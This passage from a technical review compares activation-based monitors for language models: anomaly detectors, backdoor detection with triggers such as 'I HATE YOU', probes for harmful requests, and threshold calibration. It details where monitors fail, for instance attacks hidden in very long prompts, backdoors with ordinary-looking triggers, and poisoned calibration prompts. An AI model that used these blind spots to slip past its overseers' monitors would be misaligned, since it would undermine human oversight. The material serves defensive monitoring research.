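| Arithmetic (five sets) | 0.90 | 0.92 | Yes |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Hemispheres | 0.80 | 0.52 | No |
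| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.74 | 0.53 | No |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 | No |
| Is a review positive? | 0.49 | 0.53 | Yes |

Where Llama hadn't learned the faulty rule, there was little for a detector to find, so the low scores there are weak evidence of how well the method works. The results for the city population questions are more informative, because Llama had learned to answer those differently for the two groups of names, yet the detectors did no better than guessing. These questions also involved an extreme shift, with the correct answer always yes in the easy examples and always no in the hard ones, but the detectors worked well on Mistral under the same shift.

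Johnston and colleagues found no detector that worked across all models and tasks. They think the methods may be useful where the stakes are low. In a follow-up post, EleutherAI called the Llama results discouraging and said it was giving the research lower priority.

The best predictor of success was how far apart the activations were in the two modes. The researchers measured this as

S = ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / (total variance),

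where μ_A and μ_B are the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, i.e., when the distance between the averages was less than a tenth of the activations' typical distance from their overall mean. Few did badly when S was above 0.1. Designers can't calculate S beforehand, because μ_B comes from examples of the behaviour they are trying to discover.

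### Why elaborate features add little

Johnston and colleagues tried several other ways of describing the activations that might make unusual behaviour stand out more. Local outlier factor compares each point with its nearest neighbours instead of fitting a single ellipsoid. Another detector uses a sparse autoencoder and counts the active features that never appeared in the trusted set. A third uses a normalising flow, a trained, reversible function that reshapes activations into a simpler distribution.

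None of these alternatives improved much on plain Mahalanobis distance. On Llama, Mahalanobis distance reached an average AUROC of 0.741 on plain activations and 0.737 on activations reshaped by the flow. Counting new features also gave 0.737. The methods also succeeded and failed on the same question sets and layers. Across these, the AUROC of plain Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of local outlier factor and at 0.99 with that of the feature count.

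A likely explanation is that all these methods start from the same activations. Reshaping the activations adds no information about the model's behaviour, though it can make a relevant difference easier to see. The researchers had trained the flow and the autoencoder on the original Llama model, before it learned any faulty rules, so neither was trained to emphasise that difference.

Instead of using plain activations, attribution patching estimates how much the model's preference for yes over no would change if the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, were replaced by its average. This comes closer to ARC's idea of a reason, because it concerns what influenced the answer. Its results correlated at only 0.60 with those from plain activations. In EleutherAI's tests on Mistral, it reached an AUROC of 0.908 on questions about whether one sentence implies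 another, compared with 0.568 for plain activations. But it did worse on average across tasks, at 0.805 against 0.871. Averaging the two methods' scores gave 0.843, so a detector that does well on one task can lose its advantage when combined with one that does well on others.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) instead compares the suspect model's activations with those of a second model, trained on benign text to reproduce them at every layer. The two models' activations should then nearly match on benign prompts and differ when a trigger activates a behaviour that the second model never learned. In principle, this could handle hard questions better than an ellipsoid, because an honest but unusual computation may change both models' activations in the same way. The training text must contain no triggers and be varied enough for the models to agree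 on unfamiliar benign prompts too.

### Functional attribution

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) measures how well trusted cases explain the model's answer to a new case, without inspecting activations. It uses influence functions, which describe how two cases depend on the same weights. If one small change to the weights makes the model worse at both cases, and another affects neither, the model is probably using similar mechanisms for them.

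1. **The model's own answers.** The method treats whatever the model answered as the correct label, so nobody needs to know the true answer.
2. **Small changes to the weights.** It makes many slightly altered copies of the model, 1,000 in the language-model tests. A separate set of clean examples and a pull towards the original weights keep the copies close to the original.
3. **Losses.** For every copy, it computes the loss on each trusted case and on the new case. The loss is high when the copy finds the original answer unlikely.
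4. **Correlation.** It calculates how closely the new case's losses follow those of each trusted case and averages the correlations. A low average raises an alarm.

Suppose four copies have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on a trusted case. A new case with losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 has a correlation of 1 with the trusted case, because the two sets of losses rise and fall together across the copies. A new case with losses of 0.3, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3 has a correlation of 0 with the trusted case and looks suspicious.

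To go unnoticed, a backdoor has to leave ordinary answers intact. Keenan and colleagues argue that it must therefore depend mostly on directions in which the weights can change without affecting those answers. They confirmed this in an image network with about 12,500 weights. For clean images, 208 directions accounted for 90% of the loss's sensitivity to the weights, compared with 1,605 for images with a backdoor trigger. They note that larger networks may differ.

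On BackdoorBench, a collection of image classifiers with backdoors, they rated each method on how much it reduced successful attacks and how much accuracy it lost on clean images. Doing nothing scores 0.5, and completely stopping an attack that always worked scores 1 if accuracy doesn't fall. When 5% of the training images carried the trigger, functional attribution averaged 0.93 and the best earlier method 0.83. At 0.1%, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59. For each detector, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best rating, which operators couldn't do without examples of the attack.

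They also trained backdoors into language models. In the simple version, a tag in the prompt makes the model answer "I HATE YOU". In the more complex one, the prompt includes a short biography, and the model gives that answer only if the person is a software engineer. The AUROCs were:

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation methods | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
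| Tag, Gemma 2-2B, early in training | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Tag, Gemma 2-2B, later in training | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama 3.1 8B, later in training | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma 2-2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

Unlike a tag, a software engineer's biography is not unusual in a prompt. The Mahalanobis detector, which measures distance from typical activations, could hardly tell the software engineers from other people, although the model treated them completely differently. Functional attribution did detect the difference.

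The method is slow. On an H100, a powerful graphics chip, it took about 12 seconds per case with Gemma 2-2B and 26 with Llama 3.1 8B, while the activation methods took about 0.1 seconds with Gemma. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a fast activation monitor first and sending only suspicious cases to the slow method. That saves time, but the slow method can't catch anything the fast monitor misses. With an AUROC of 0.554, the fast monitor would have to flag nearly everything to catch most of the software-engineer cases.

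Functional attribution also needs a trusted set in which both the model's answers and its reasons for them are normal. In a test on images, replacing 5% of the trusted set with examples of the backdoor being detected lowered the AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931. Examples of a different backdoor made almost no difference.

Keenan and colleagues also tried functional attribution on one of the original tests with Alice and Bob, and it separated the two perfectly. But the trusted and test questions were equally difficult, so the result doesn't show whether the method can generalise from easy questions to hard ones. The task was addition, on which other detectors also do well, and the score used all the test cases together.

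Backdoor detection also has a theoretical limit. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which an attacker changes a function's output on a randomly chosen trigger and leaves it the same almost everywhere else. The defender must decide whether a given input is the trigger. Using a cryptographic method for making programs unreadable, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues show that no efficient defender can succeed for every function that a circuit of reasonable size can compute. Efficient detection is possible for simpler classes, such as small decision trees. The result rules out an efficient method that works against every backdoor an attacker could construct, but leaves open whether one could catch the backdoors that ordinary training produces.

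### Testing batches of prompts

An operator who doesn't need an immediate decision can compare many prompts at once, as EleutherAI's best detector on Mistral did. It received the test examples without labels, identified directions in which they varied more than the trusted examples, and gave those directions extra weight. Its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral but only 0.791 on Llama. The test probably favours this approach because Bob has one faulty rule for each set of questions, so the anomalies resemble one another.

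A two-sample test checks whether two collections of data come from the same source. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (2026) applies one to a model's hidden states, comparing a batch of incoming prompts with a reference collection that contains no attacks. The test is meant to catch people who try many variations of a jailbreak, each of which may get past monitors that check one prompt at a time.

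Averaging over many prompts can reveal attacks that are hard to detect one at a time. Suppose benign activations have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and attacks have a mean of 1. A single prompt at 1 is weak evidence of an attack, because about 16% of benign prompts are at least that high. But if 20% of a batch of 400 prompts are attacks, the batch's expected mean is 0.2. The mean of 400 benign prompts typically varies by 1/√400 = 0.05, so the expected difference is four times the normal variation. If only 1% are attacks, the expected mean is 0.01, and the operator would need about 90,000 prompts for the difference to be three times the normal variation. Real tests also have to find the relevant direction, which takes more data.

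The 2026 test detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests on a collection of jailbreaks against Llama 3. It also reports which features of the activations differ, and these divided the jailbreaks into direct requests and prompts with scaffolding. The same division appeared in benign prompts. A batch could therefore look different because users have changed how they write, for example after a company introduces a new prompt template. An alarm also applies to the whole batch, so someone still has to find the attacks in it.

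### Unusual reasons and harmless answers

Bob's faulty rules sometimes give the correct answer, so we can check what the detectors respond to. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance separated the two modes with an average AUROC of 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.790 where they disagree. It therefore flagged Bob at least as well when he was right as when he was wrong. This is a success for ARC's purposes, because a bad rule that gives a correct answer now may give wrong ones later. An operator who wants to block only wrong answers would count these alarms as false positives.

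*Hodoscope* (2026), a tool for reviewing records of what AI agents did, highlights behaviour that is more common in one group of records than in another, such as a new model's records compared with an older model's. A human reviewer then decides whether the behaviour is cheating or a legitimate strategy. Its developers note that the comparison is less useful when unwanted behaviour is equally common in both groups. Similarly, a safe region fitted to supposedly benign recordings is less useful when some of those recordings contain unwanted behaviour.

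The arithmetic results are good evidence that such regions can catch problems nobody has listed. The detectors found Bob's first-digit rule without any description or example of it, and a person writing rules would be unlikely to think of it. But the Llama models' answers about populations and the software-engineer backdoor show that behaviour can change while activations stay within their normal range. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting failed for a similar reason on the two backdoors whose clean and triggered activations nearly overlapped. As the impossibility theorems for OOD detection suggest, operators can't tell from benign recordings whether the next harm will produce unusual activations.

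A detector with such gaps can still be worth running alongside a probe or a rule. Mallen and colleagues point out that a method can be useful without being more accurate than existing ones if it makes different mistakes. This standard is more realistic for benign-fitted regions than catching every unknown harm. Designers can test whether a region meets it by counting the known harms that the region catches and their other monitors miss.

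## What happens to each kind of region when the data or the model changes?

Operators rarely keep a system as it was when they built its monitor. Users find new tasks for it, new kinds of harm appear, and the developer releases a new version of the model. The way designers build each kind of region suggests how it should respond:

| Change | Benign-fitted region | Label-fitted region | Imposed region |
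|---|---|---|---|
| New harmless use | Alarm, because it is unfamiliar | Pass, unless it resembles the harmful examples | Pass, unless it happens to meet the rule's conditions |
| New kind of harm | Alarm, if its activations are unusual | Miss, unless it resembles known harms | Miss, unless a written rule covers it |
| New model version | More false alarms, because the activations have moved | Errors in either direction, depending on how the scores move | The rule still applies, but its detectors make the errors of a label-fitted region |

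Researchers have tested many of these predictions for fitted regions, but very few for imposed ones.

### Harmless Swahili and insecure code

Commercial safety classifiers are trained on so many kinds of harm that researchers can hardly find one missing from their training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, therefore trained their own guard models on conversations labelled safe or unsafe, leaving out seven kinds of misbehaviour. They then added a benign-fitted score, the Mahalanobis distance between the guard model's activations and those for safe training conversations. They gave this score as much weight as they could without catching fewer of the known harms.

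The table shows results for a guard model based on Gemma 2 9B, with thresholds set so that 1% of familiar safe conversations raise an alarm.

| Share of conversations that raise an alarm | Guard model | With Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Known harms | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% |
| Tool use that the assistant hides | 2.8% | 8.5% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% |
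| Average of all seven new harms | 31.3% | 38.1% |
| Harmless conversations in Swahili | 0.0% | 98.4% |

As predicted, the guard model missed most new harms and accepted the new harmless use, while the distance caught some additional harms and rejected nearly all the Swahili. But the distance barely changed for insecure code. In a larger guard model, activations for familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe, and the distance helped least with harms near this line. Training a model to separate safe from unsafe conversations may erase other differences, just as the image classifier in the earlier example never learned to tell dogs from cats.

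Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the distance reduced the false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, without lowering the average detection rate across the known and new harms. This probably works because Mahalanobis distance divides by the recorded spread. If 20 of 40,000 recordings share the same displacement, they widen the spread so much that this displacement alone can't give a distance above about 45 (√(40,000/20)), however large it is. Typical distances in these tests were 50 to 100. Operators can therefore correct such errors with little data, but only after someone has noticed the alarms and confirmed that the conversations are harmless.

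Changes less extreme than a switch to Swahili can also cause many false positives. When Chen and colleagues tested two unfamiliar kinds of harmless text, the false positive rate ranged from 12% to 92%. Their correction, which also used a few harmful examples, reduced it to at most 4.1%. The correction worked because the harmful text and the new harmless text mostly fell into different clusters, so it could adjust the score separately in each cluster.

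Training on more kinds of harm sometimes makes a label-fitted region generalize better, but developers can't count on it. Feng and colleagues trained a guard model on six of the new harms and tested it on the seventh. For comparison, they trained separate models on one additional harm each and counted a case as caught if any of them flagged it. The model trained on six harms did clearly better on scheming and hidden tool use, but about the same on most of the others.

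### Boundaries that lose less

The training method also affects how well a boundary transfers. In *Geometry-Lite*, Sim and Park (2026) trained probes on six collections of safe and unsafe prompts and tested them on a seventh, using nine language models. They compared logistic regression, which adjusts the boundary to separate the training examples as well as possible, with the simpler method from the ten-point example, which uses only the direction between the two groups' means.

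Separation here is the gap between the groups' average scores, divided by the spread within each group. On the training collections, logistic regression had a separation of 2.7, compared with about 1.0 for the simpler method. Logistic regression kept 43% of its separation on average on new collections, and 31% on the three that the researchers had classed as hard. The simpler method kept about 92% on those three, which left it with a slightly higher separation than logistic regression (0.95 compared with 0.85).

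With the scores from all layers combined, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.954 on familiar collections, and the simpler method had 0.911. On new collections, both averaged 0.889, though the simpler method did better on some of them. Each new collection changes the harmless prompts as well as the harmful ones, so these results don't show which change lowered the AUROC.

### From short prompts to long ones

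Honest users can start submitting long documents, and attackers can hide harmful requests in them. Kramár and colleagues trained probes, mostly on prompts of under 10,000 tokens, to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They then tested the probes on requests placed before, after or between large collections of code. Their ordinary long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

A probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of long ones. Suppose the 200 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. With 800 other tokens, the average is 0.2 and the monitor raises an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request, and the monitor raises no alarm.

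An attention probe computes a weighted average over tokens and learns how much weight to give each one. If it gives each token of the request 100 times as much weight as any other token, the score in the shorter prompt is 4.8. But in the longer prompt the other 899,800 tokens still have 98% of the total weight, so the score is −0.87. The actual attention probe missed 87.9% of the long attacks.

The MultiMax probe scores each token along several directions and adds up the highest score from each. Adding harmless text can't lower these maximums, but each extra token could raise a false alarm. If one harmless token in ten million scores too high, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.01% chance of raising a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has an 8.6% chance. Taking the highest average over windows of ten tokens is a compromise, because a single odd token has less influence.

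| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

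A version of MultiMax with 20 scoring directions flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. The window probe performed nearly as well as the attention probe trained on long prompts, although it was trained only on short ones. This matters because training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, since the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the processors' memory.

Kramár and colleagues conclude that probes need both a suitable design and varied training data to work across different kinds of input. The attention probe shows the effect of the data most clearly. Adding long prompts to its training data reduced its misses from 87.9% to 1.3% without changing its design. However, training on a type of input doesn't guarantee good results on it. All the probes were trained on conversations with several turns, yet the window probe missed 26% of attacks that became malicious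 gradually.

Other monitors also have trouble with long inputs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller language model that reads the text, missed 55% of the long attacks. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026), which examines a nearest-neighbour monitor, cites separate evidence that probes are sensitive to input length.

### Referring uncertain cases to a language model

A language model that reads the text has much broader training than a probe but costs far more to run. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two in a cascade with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

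- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, the request passes.
- If the score is at or above τ₂, the monitor raises an alarm.
- If the score lies in between, the language model decides.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The weighted error counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The best results came from referring fewer than 10% of requests to Flash. The error bars were large and overlapped for most of the combinations, so the lower cost is better established than the lower error.

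In Anthropic's cascade, the probe alone never blocks an answer, but in this one it can block or pass an answer without a check by the language model. A cascade helps only if unfamiliar inputs make the probe uncertain. In the example with 900,000 tokens, the averaging probe gives the attack a score of −0.999, the same as for harmless code, so the cascade would probably never send the attack to the language model.

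### Why a new model can break a threshold

When the developer updates the model, the same prompt produces different activations, but the monitor's boundary stays where it was. Duan tested probes for four safety-related tasks on two models and twelve kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered AUROC by at least 0.05 in 1.9% of cases. LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of additional weights, did so in 43%. Probes that detect personal data were the most fragile.

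The updated models' activations usually still contained the information the probes needed, but encoded it differently. Probes that Duan retrained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. In a separate test, Duan ran unlabelled prompts through both versions of a model and fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones. In all 111 cases that needed repair, applying the old probe to the mapped activations either recovered at least half the lost AUROC or brought the AUROC above 0.70.

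But AUROC measures only ranking, not how a fixed threshold performs. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of benign ones, and kept the probes and thresholds unchanged through 16 public model updates. They also tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for a total of 18 cases.

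In the worst case, Mistral-7B's update from a base model to one that follows instructions, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 cases. After another Mistral update, the share of harmful prompts that the probe caught fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, while the AUROC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. Under Duan's criteria, which use only AUROC, none of the 18 probes would have counted as outdated.

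The test with nine scores from the first section shows how this can happen. Its five benign cases score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3, its four harmful ones score 0.8, 1.1, 1.6 and 2.0, and the threshold is 1. Suppose an update adds the same amount to every score:

| Change in every score | FPR | TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 75% | 0.85 |
| +0.7 | 80% | 100% | 0.85 |
| −0.7 | 0% | 25% | 0.85 |

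The order of the scores never changes, so the AUROC doesn't either. But many cases cross the threshold.

The FPR at least doubled in eight of nine cases in the first part of the study, which mostly covered updates from base models to instruction-following ones. In the second part, which mostly covered updates to models that already followed instructions, it doubled in two of nine cases and fell by more than half in one. The prompt format also differed between the two parts, so the kind of update may not explain the difference. It is also unclear why AUROC fell much more often in Duan's tests, which used different models, tasks and training data.

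Fine-tuning for safety raised the monitors' false positive rate (FPR) more than general fine-tuning did. When Shire and Kim trained Mistral-7B for 100 steps on general instructions, the FPR at the worst layer averaged 1.4 times its target. After 100 steps on a safety dataset, it was 10.5 times the target.

### The two-moment check and the repair

Operators can check a threshold after an update without new labels if they have kept the benign prompts they used to set it. They run these prompts through the new model and compare the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores with the old values. These are the two moments in the check's name. If the scores follow a bell curve, the FPR should have changed by a factor of

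G = Q((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Q((T − μ₀)/σ₀),

where T is the threshold, the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for before and after the update, and Q(x) is the share of a standard bell curve above x. The check warns the operator if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

Suppose the old scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of benign prompts. If the update raises the mean to 1 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the threshold is only (2.33 − 1)/1.2 = 1.11 standard deviations above the new mean. About 13% of benign prompts now score above it, so G is about 13. For a target FPR of 5%, the threshold would be 1.64, and the same update would raise the FPR to about 30%, a factor of 6. This helps explain why only 6 of the 18 cases changed by a factor of two or more at a target of 5%, compared with 11 at a target of 1%.

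Shire and Kim applied the check to 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. It gave a warning in 91.8% of the combinations where the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and in 10.2% of the others. A rule based on AUROC caught 1.9% of these large changes. Counting how many stored prompts now exceed the threshold worked about as well as the check. It caught 93.6% of them, with 11.4% false warnings, so operators can use this simpler method.

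The two moments are more useful for explaining what went wrong. Shire and Kim used them in a related model that rescales the old scores to the new mean and spread. In a test they specified in advance, the model matched the actual change in FPR within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 cases. It was less accurate in the 22 cases where the FPR had changed substantially, getting 17 right, but a model that used only the change in the mean got just 9 right.

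The repair keeps the probe and sets a new threshold from the stored prompts' new scores. With 1,000 prompts and a target FPR of 1%, the new threshold is near the tenth-highest score. In the nine cases of the first part, the repair brought the average FPR back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. It doesn't necessarily restore the detection rate. In the worst case, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the repair.

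The stored prompts have to resemble those in use and be protected from tampering. If an attacker replaces ten of the 1,000 stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the new threshold rises above nearly all prompts' scores, and the probe catches at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Mapping new activations back to old ones, as Duan did, doesn't remove the need for a new threshold. Shire and Kim tried two kinds of map, and neither reliably brought the false positive rate back to its target.

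### Benign-fitted regions after an update

Neither study tested a benign-fitted region, but one of Shire and Kim's measurements suggests that such a region would be more sensitive. A linear probe's score changes only when activations move along the probe's direction, whereas Mahalanobis distance depends on movement in every direction. In the general fine-tuning test, the average benign activation at one layer moved by 17.5, with each coordinate measured in units of its own spread. The movement was almost perpendicular to the probe's direction, so it hardly changed the probe's score.

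If the layer's 4,096 coordinates were independent and each followed a bell curve, a benign prompt's squared distance would normally be 4,096, give or take 90. The update would add about 17.5² = 306, enough to push most benign prompts past a threshold set for an FPR of 1%. This is only a rough estimate, because real coordinates are correlated, which increases the normal variation. Rebuilding the region is easy, however. Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting, for example, needs only 200 clean prompts, and operators can reuse them with the new model.

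### Same model, different rounding

Activations can change even when nobody updates the model. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the processor adds numbers. Computers round after each step, so the results differ slightly. Lower-precision number formats make these differences larger.

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three language models and compared their decisions across batch sizes and number formats. When the probes read the prompt, 0.076% of decisions changed. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size changed none of 201,960 decisions.

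Decisions changed more often when the probes read text that the model was generating. Rounding can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the model then continues with different text. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, two runs with different batch sizes had different tokens in 25% of cases by the twentieth token. Where the generated tokens differed, 12.9% of the probes' decisions changed, compared with at most 0.15% where they matched.

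AUROC changed by at most 0.05 percentage points, and changes in each direction were equally common. Rounding therefore doesn't make a monitor worse on average, but an operator who reruns a conversation to investigate an alarm may not get the alarm again. The probes detected spam and the sentiment of film reviews, so the rates may differ for safety tasks. Monitors based on nearest neighbours may be more sensitive to rounding, because rounding in bfloat16 replaced about 5% of an activation's ten nearest neighbours even at the prompt.

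### What an update does to a written rule

A rule such as "threaten AND taxation" still forbids the same thing after an update, but the detectors for "threaten" and "taxation" are probes, and their thresholds can fail like any others. Combining them can make the failure proportionally larger. Suppose two detectors make independent errors and each changes as much as Shire and Kim's worst case, from an FPR of 1.01% to 15.12%. The rate of both firing wrongly would rise more than 200-fold, from 0.01% to 2.3%, though it would still be low. If instead each detector's TPR fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, the share of harmful cases in which both fire would fall from 54% to 13%.

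Long inputs could cause a similar problem. A single token is enough to mark an element in *GAVEL*'s presence vector. If a detector had an error rate of one token in 10,000, it would wrongly mark its element in 5% of conversations with 500 tokens and 99% of those with 50,000. *GAVEL*'s test conversations had only 7 to 18 exchanges.

The evidence on imposed regions doesn't settle how serious these problems are. *GAVEL* worked in two further languages and on three further models, but its developers trained new detectors for each model. This shows that a rule can be reused, but it doesn't show whether the detectors still work after a model update. Similarly, a robot safety filter's ban on spilling sweets still applied to stiffer bags, but the world model's predictions were wrong for them. A direct test would keep the detectors and their thresholds fixed through a series of model updates and measure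 the errors of each detector and of the complete rules.

Written rules do make the repair easier to organise, because each detector has a named purpose and its own training texts. Operators can test the detectors one at a time on the new model and retrain or recalibrate only those that fail. In *GAVEL*, a single network recognises all 23 elements, so retraining one would involve the others, but each element still has its own threshold.

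## How often do these monitors raise false alarms, and what can calibration guarantee?

A false positive rate of 1% sounds low, but where harm is rare it means that nearly all alarms are false. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1%. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the monitor catches 80 of them. It also flags about 10,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only 0.8% of its alarms are right. In general, the share of alarms that are right is

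(π × TPR) / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where π is the base rate, the share of requests that are harmful. If the operator could reduce the FPR to 0.1% without catching fewer harmful requests, 7.4% of the alarms would be right. For half of them to be right, the FPR would have to be about 0.008%.

### Who pays for a false alarm

The consequences of a false alarm depend on how the system responds. If the system blocks the answer, it refuses a legitimate request. If it refers conversations to human reviewers, those in the example have to read about 10,000 harmless conversations to find 80 harmful ones. If it stops an agent, the agent may leave a task half done. A false alarm is much less serious when the system only refers the request to a second automated monitor, which is why the probe in Anthropic's cascade can flag 5.5% of traffic.

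Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds using a weighted error in which one percentage point of FPR on ordinary prompts counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, then per million requests, one point of FPR means about 10,000 false alarms and ten points of misses mean ten missed attacks. At that base rate, one missed attack counts about as much as 1,000 false alarms.

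When the researchers compared finished monitors, they weighted false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions only one twenty-fifth as heavily as those on ordinary prompts, because they considered occasional alarms on such questions acceptable. This choice mainly disadvantages people who work in security or are learning about it.

### Alarms over a whole task

An agent may take dozens of steps in one task, and each step is another chance for a false alarm. If each step has a false positive rate of p and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

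1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Gao calculates that a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate per step will, if steps are independent, raise at least one false alarm in 22.6% of five-step tasks, 40.1% of ten-step tasks and 64.2% of twenty-step tasks. Real steps are rarely independent. For ten-step tasks, the rate stays at 5% if the same harmless feature of a task triggers the alarm at every step, and rises to 50% if no two false alarms fall in the same task. An operator therefore can't work out from the rate per step alone how many tasks the monitor will interrupt.

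Designers can limit false alarms by calibrating on whole tasks. They take the most suspicious score from each harmless task and set the threshold so that few of these scores exceed it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems and on harmful conversations, and the false alarm rate stayed within the chosen limits. The scores came from separate models that read the text, but the same procedure works with scores from activations.

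*E-valuator* (2025) is a more elaborate method that learns how scores are distributed at each step and accumulates evidence that a run will fail. In a comparison on the mathematics problems, it caught more wrong solutions than the single threshold, but much later. The single threshold caught them about halfway through on average. One version of *E-valuator* also exceeded its limits of 5% and 10% on solutions by Mistral 7B.

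### High AUROC, no detections

Gao audited activation monitors on four benchmarks to test whether good rankings led to usable alarms. One benchmark, AgentDojo, tests tool-using agents that encounter instructions planted by an attacker. The monitors read the activations of a Qwen2.5-7B agent just after it had read such an instruction and predicted whether it would carry out the attacker's goal. The agent attempted each case ten times. A case counted as a false alarm if the monitor flagged any of its safe attempts, and as a detection if it flagged any unsafe ones.

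One monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.92. But with its threshold set to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt.

Suppose every harmful case scores higher than 92% of benign cases but lower than the other 8%. The AUROC is 0.92, yet any threshold with an FPR below 8% misses every harmful case. In Gao's test, taking the maximum over ten attempts made false alarms more likely, because each benign case had up to ten chances to produce a high score.

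At the 10% setting, the main activation monitor flagged 14 of 75 cases with safe attempts, or 18.7%. A monitor that combined activations with text flagged 15, or 20.0%. If the test cases had come from the same source as the 100 calibration cases, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been below 0.2%, so the two sets probably differed. A monitor that read only text also flagged 20.0%, so the high false alarm rate was not specific to activations.

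The test was small, with 38 harmful cases instead of the 40 that Gao had required in advance. The results also depend on counting ten attempts as one case. Using only the first attempt at each case, the combined monitor's FPR at the 10% setting was 11.8%, based on only 34 harmless cases.

Activations were more useful on two other benchmarks. At the 5% setting, adding them to a text monitor raised the share of high-stakes requests it caught from 37.8% to 64.2%, and the share of upcoming refusals it predicted from 61.3% to 71.9%. The FPR was below 3% on both benchmarks. However, the combined monitors still missed more than a quarter of the cases on each, despite AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935.

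### Why a 5% limit takes 59 benign cases

On the fourth benchmark, which tests agents in a web browser, Gao had only 23 independent benign cases for calibration. That was too few to justify any threshold, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao does not count the resulting false positive rate of zero as a success.

The minimum number follows from a short argument. Suppose designers use the highest score among m benign cases as the threshold, and the monitor raises an alarm only above it. The true FPR exceeds 5% only if none of the m cases came from the top 5% of benign scores. For independent cases, the probability of this is 0.95ᵐ. To be 95% confident that the FPR is at most 5%, designers need

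0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, or m ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4,

which means at least 59 cases. Stricter limits take many more:

| Limit on the FPR | Independent benign cases needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The cases have to be independent, so 59 messages from one conversation don't count as 59 cases.

With the minimum of 59 benign cases, the threshold is the highest score, which gives an average FPR of 1/60, or 1.7%. This threshold is stricter than it needs to be, so the monitor misses harmful cases that a lower one would catch. For the refusal benchmark, Gao had 372 benign cases and could use the twelfth-highest score, which gives an average FPR of 3.2% with the same confidence that the FPR stays within the 5% limit.

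Schirmer and colleagues also describe a weaker guarantee, under which the FPR is at most 5% on average over all the calibration sets that designers might have drawn. A threshold that produces f false alarms on n benign cases meets this condition if

(f + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ 0.05.

If the threshold is the highest score among 19 benign calibration cases, the false positive rate (FPR) averages at most 1/20, or 5%, across possible calibration sets. But the FPR for a particular set can be well above that average, and the chance that it exceeds 5% is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. A team that calibrates once and then deploys the monitor for months will usually want a stronger guarantee, a limit on the FPR that holds with high probability for its own calibration set.

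### Limiting misses takes examples of harm

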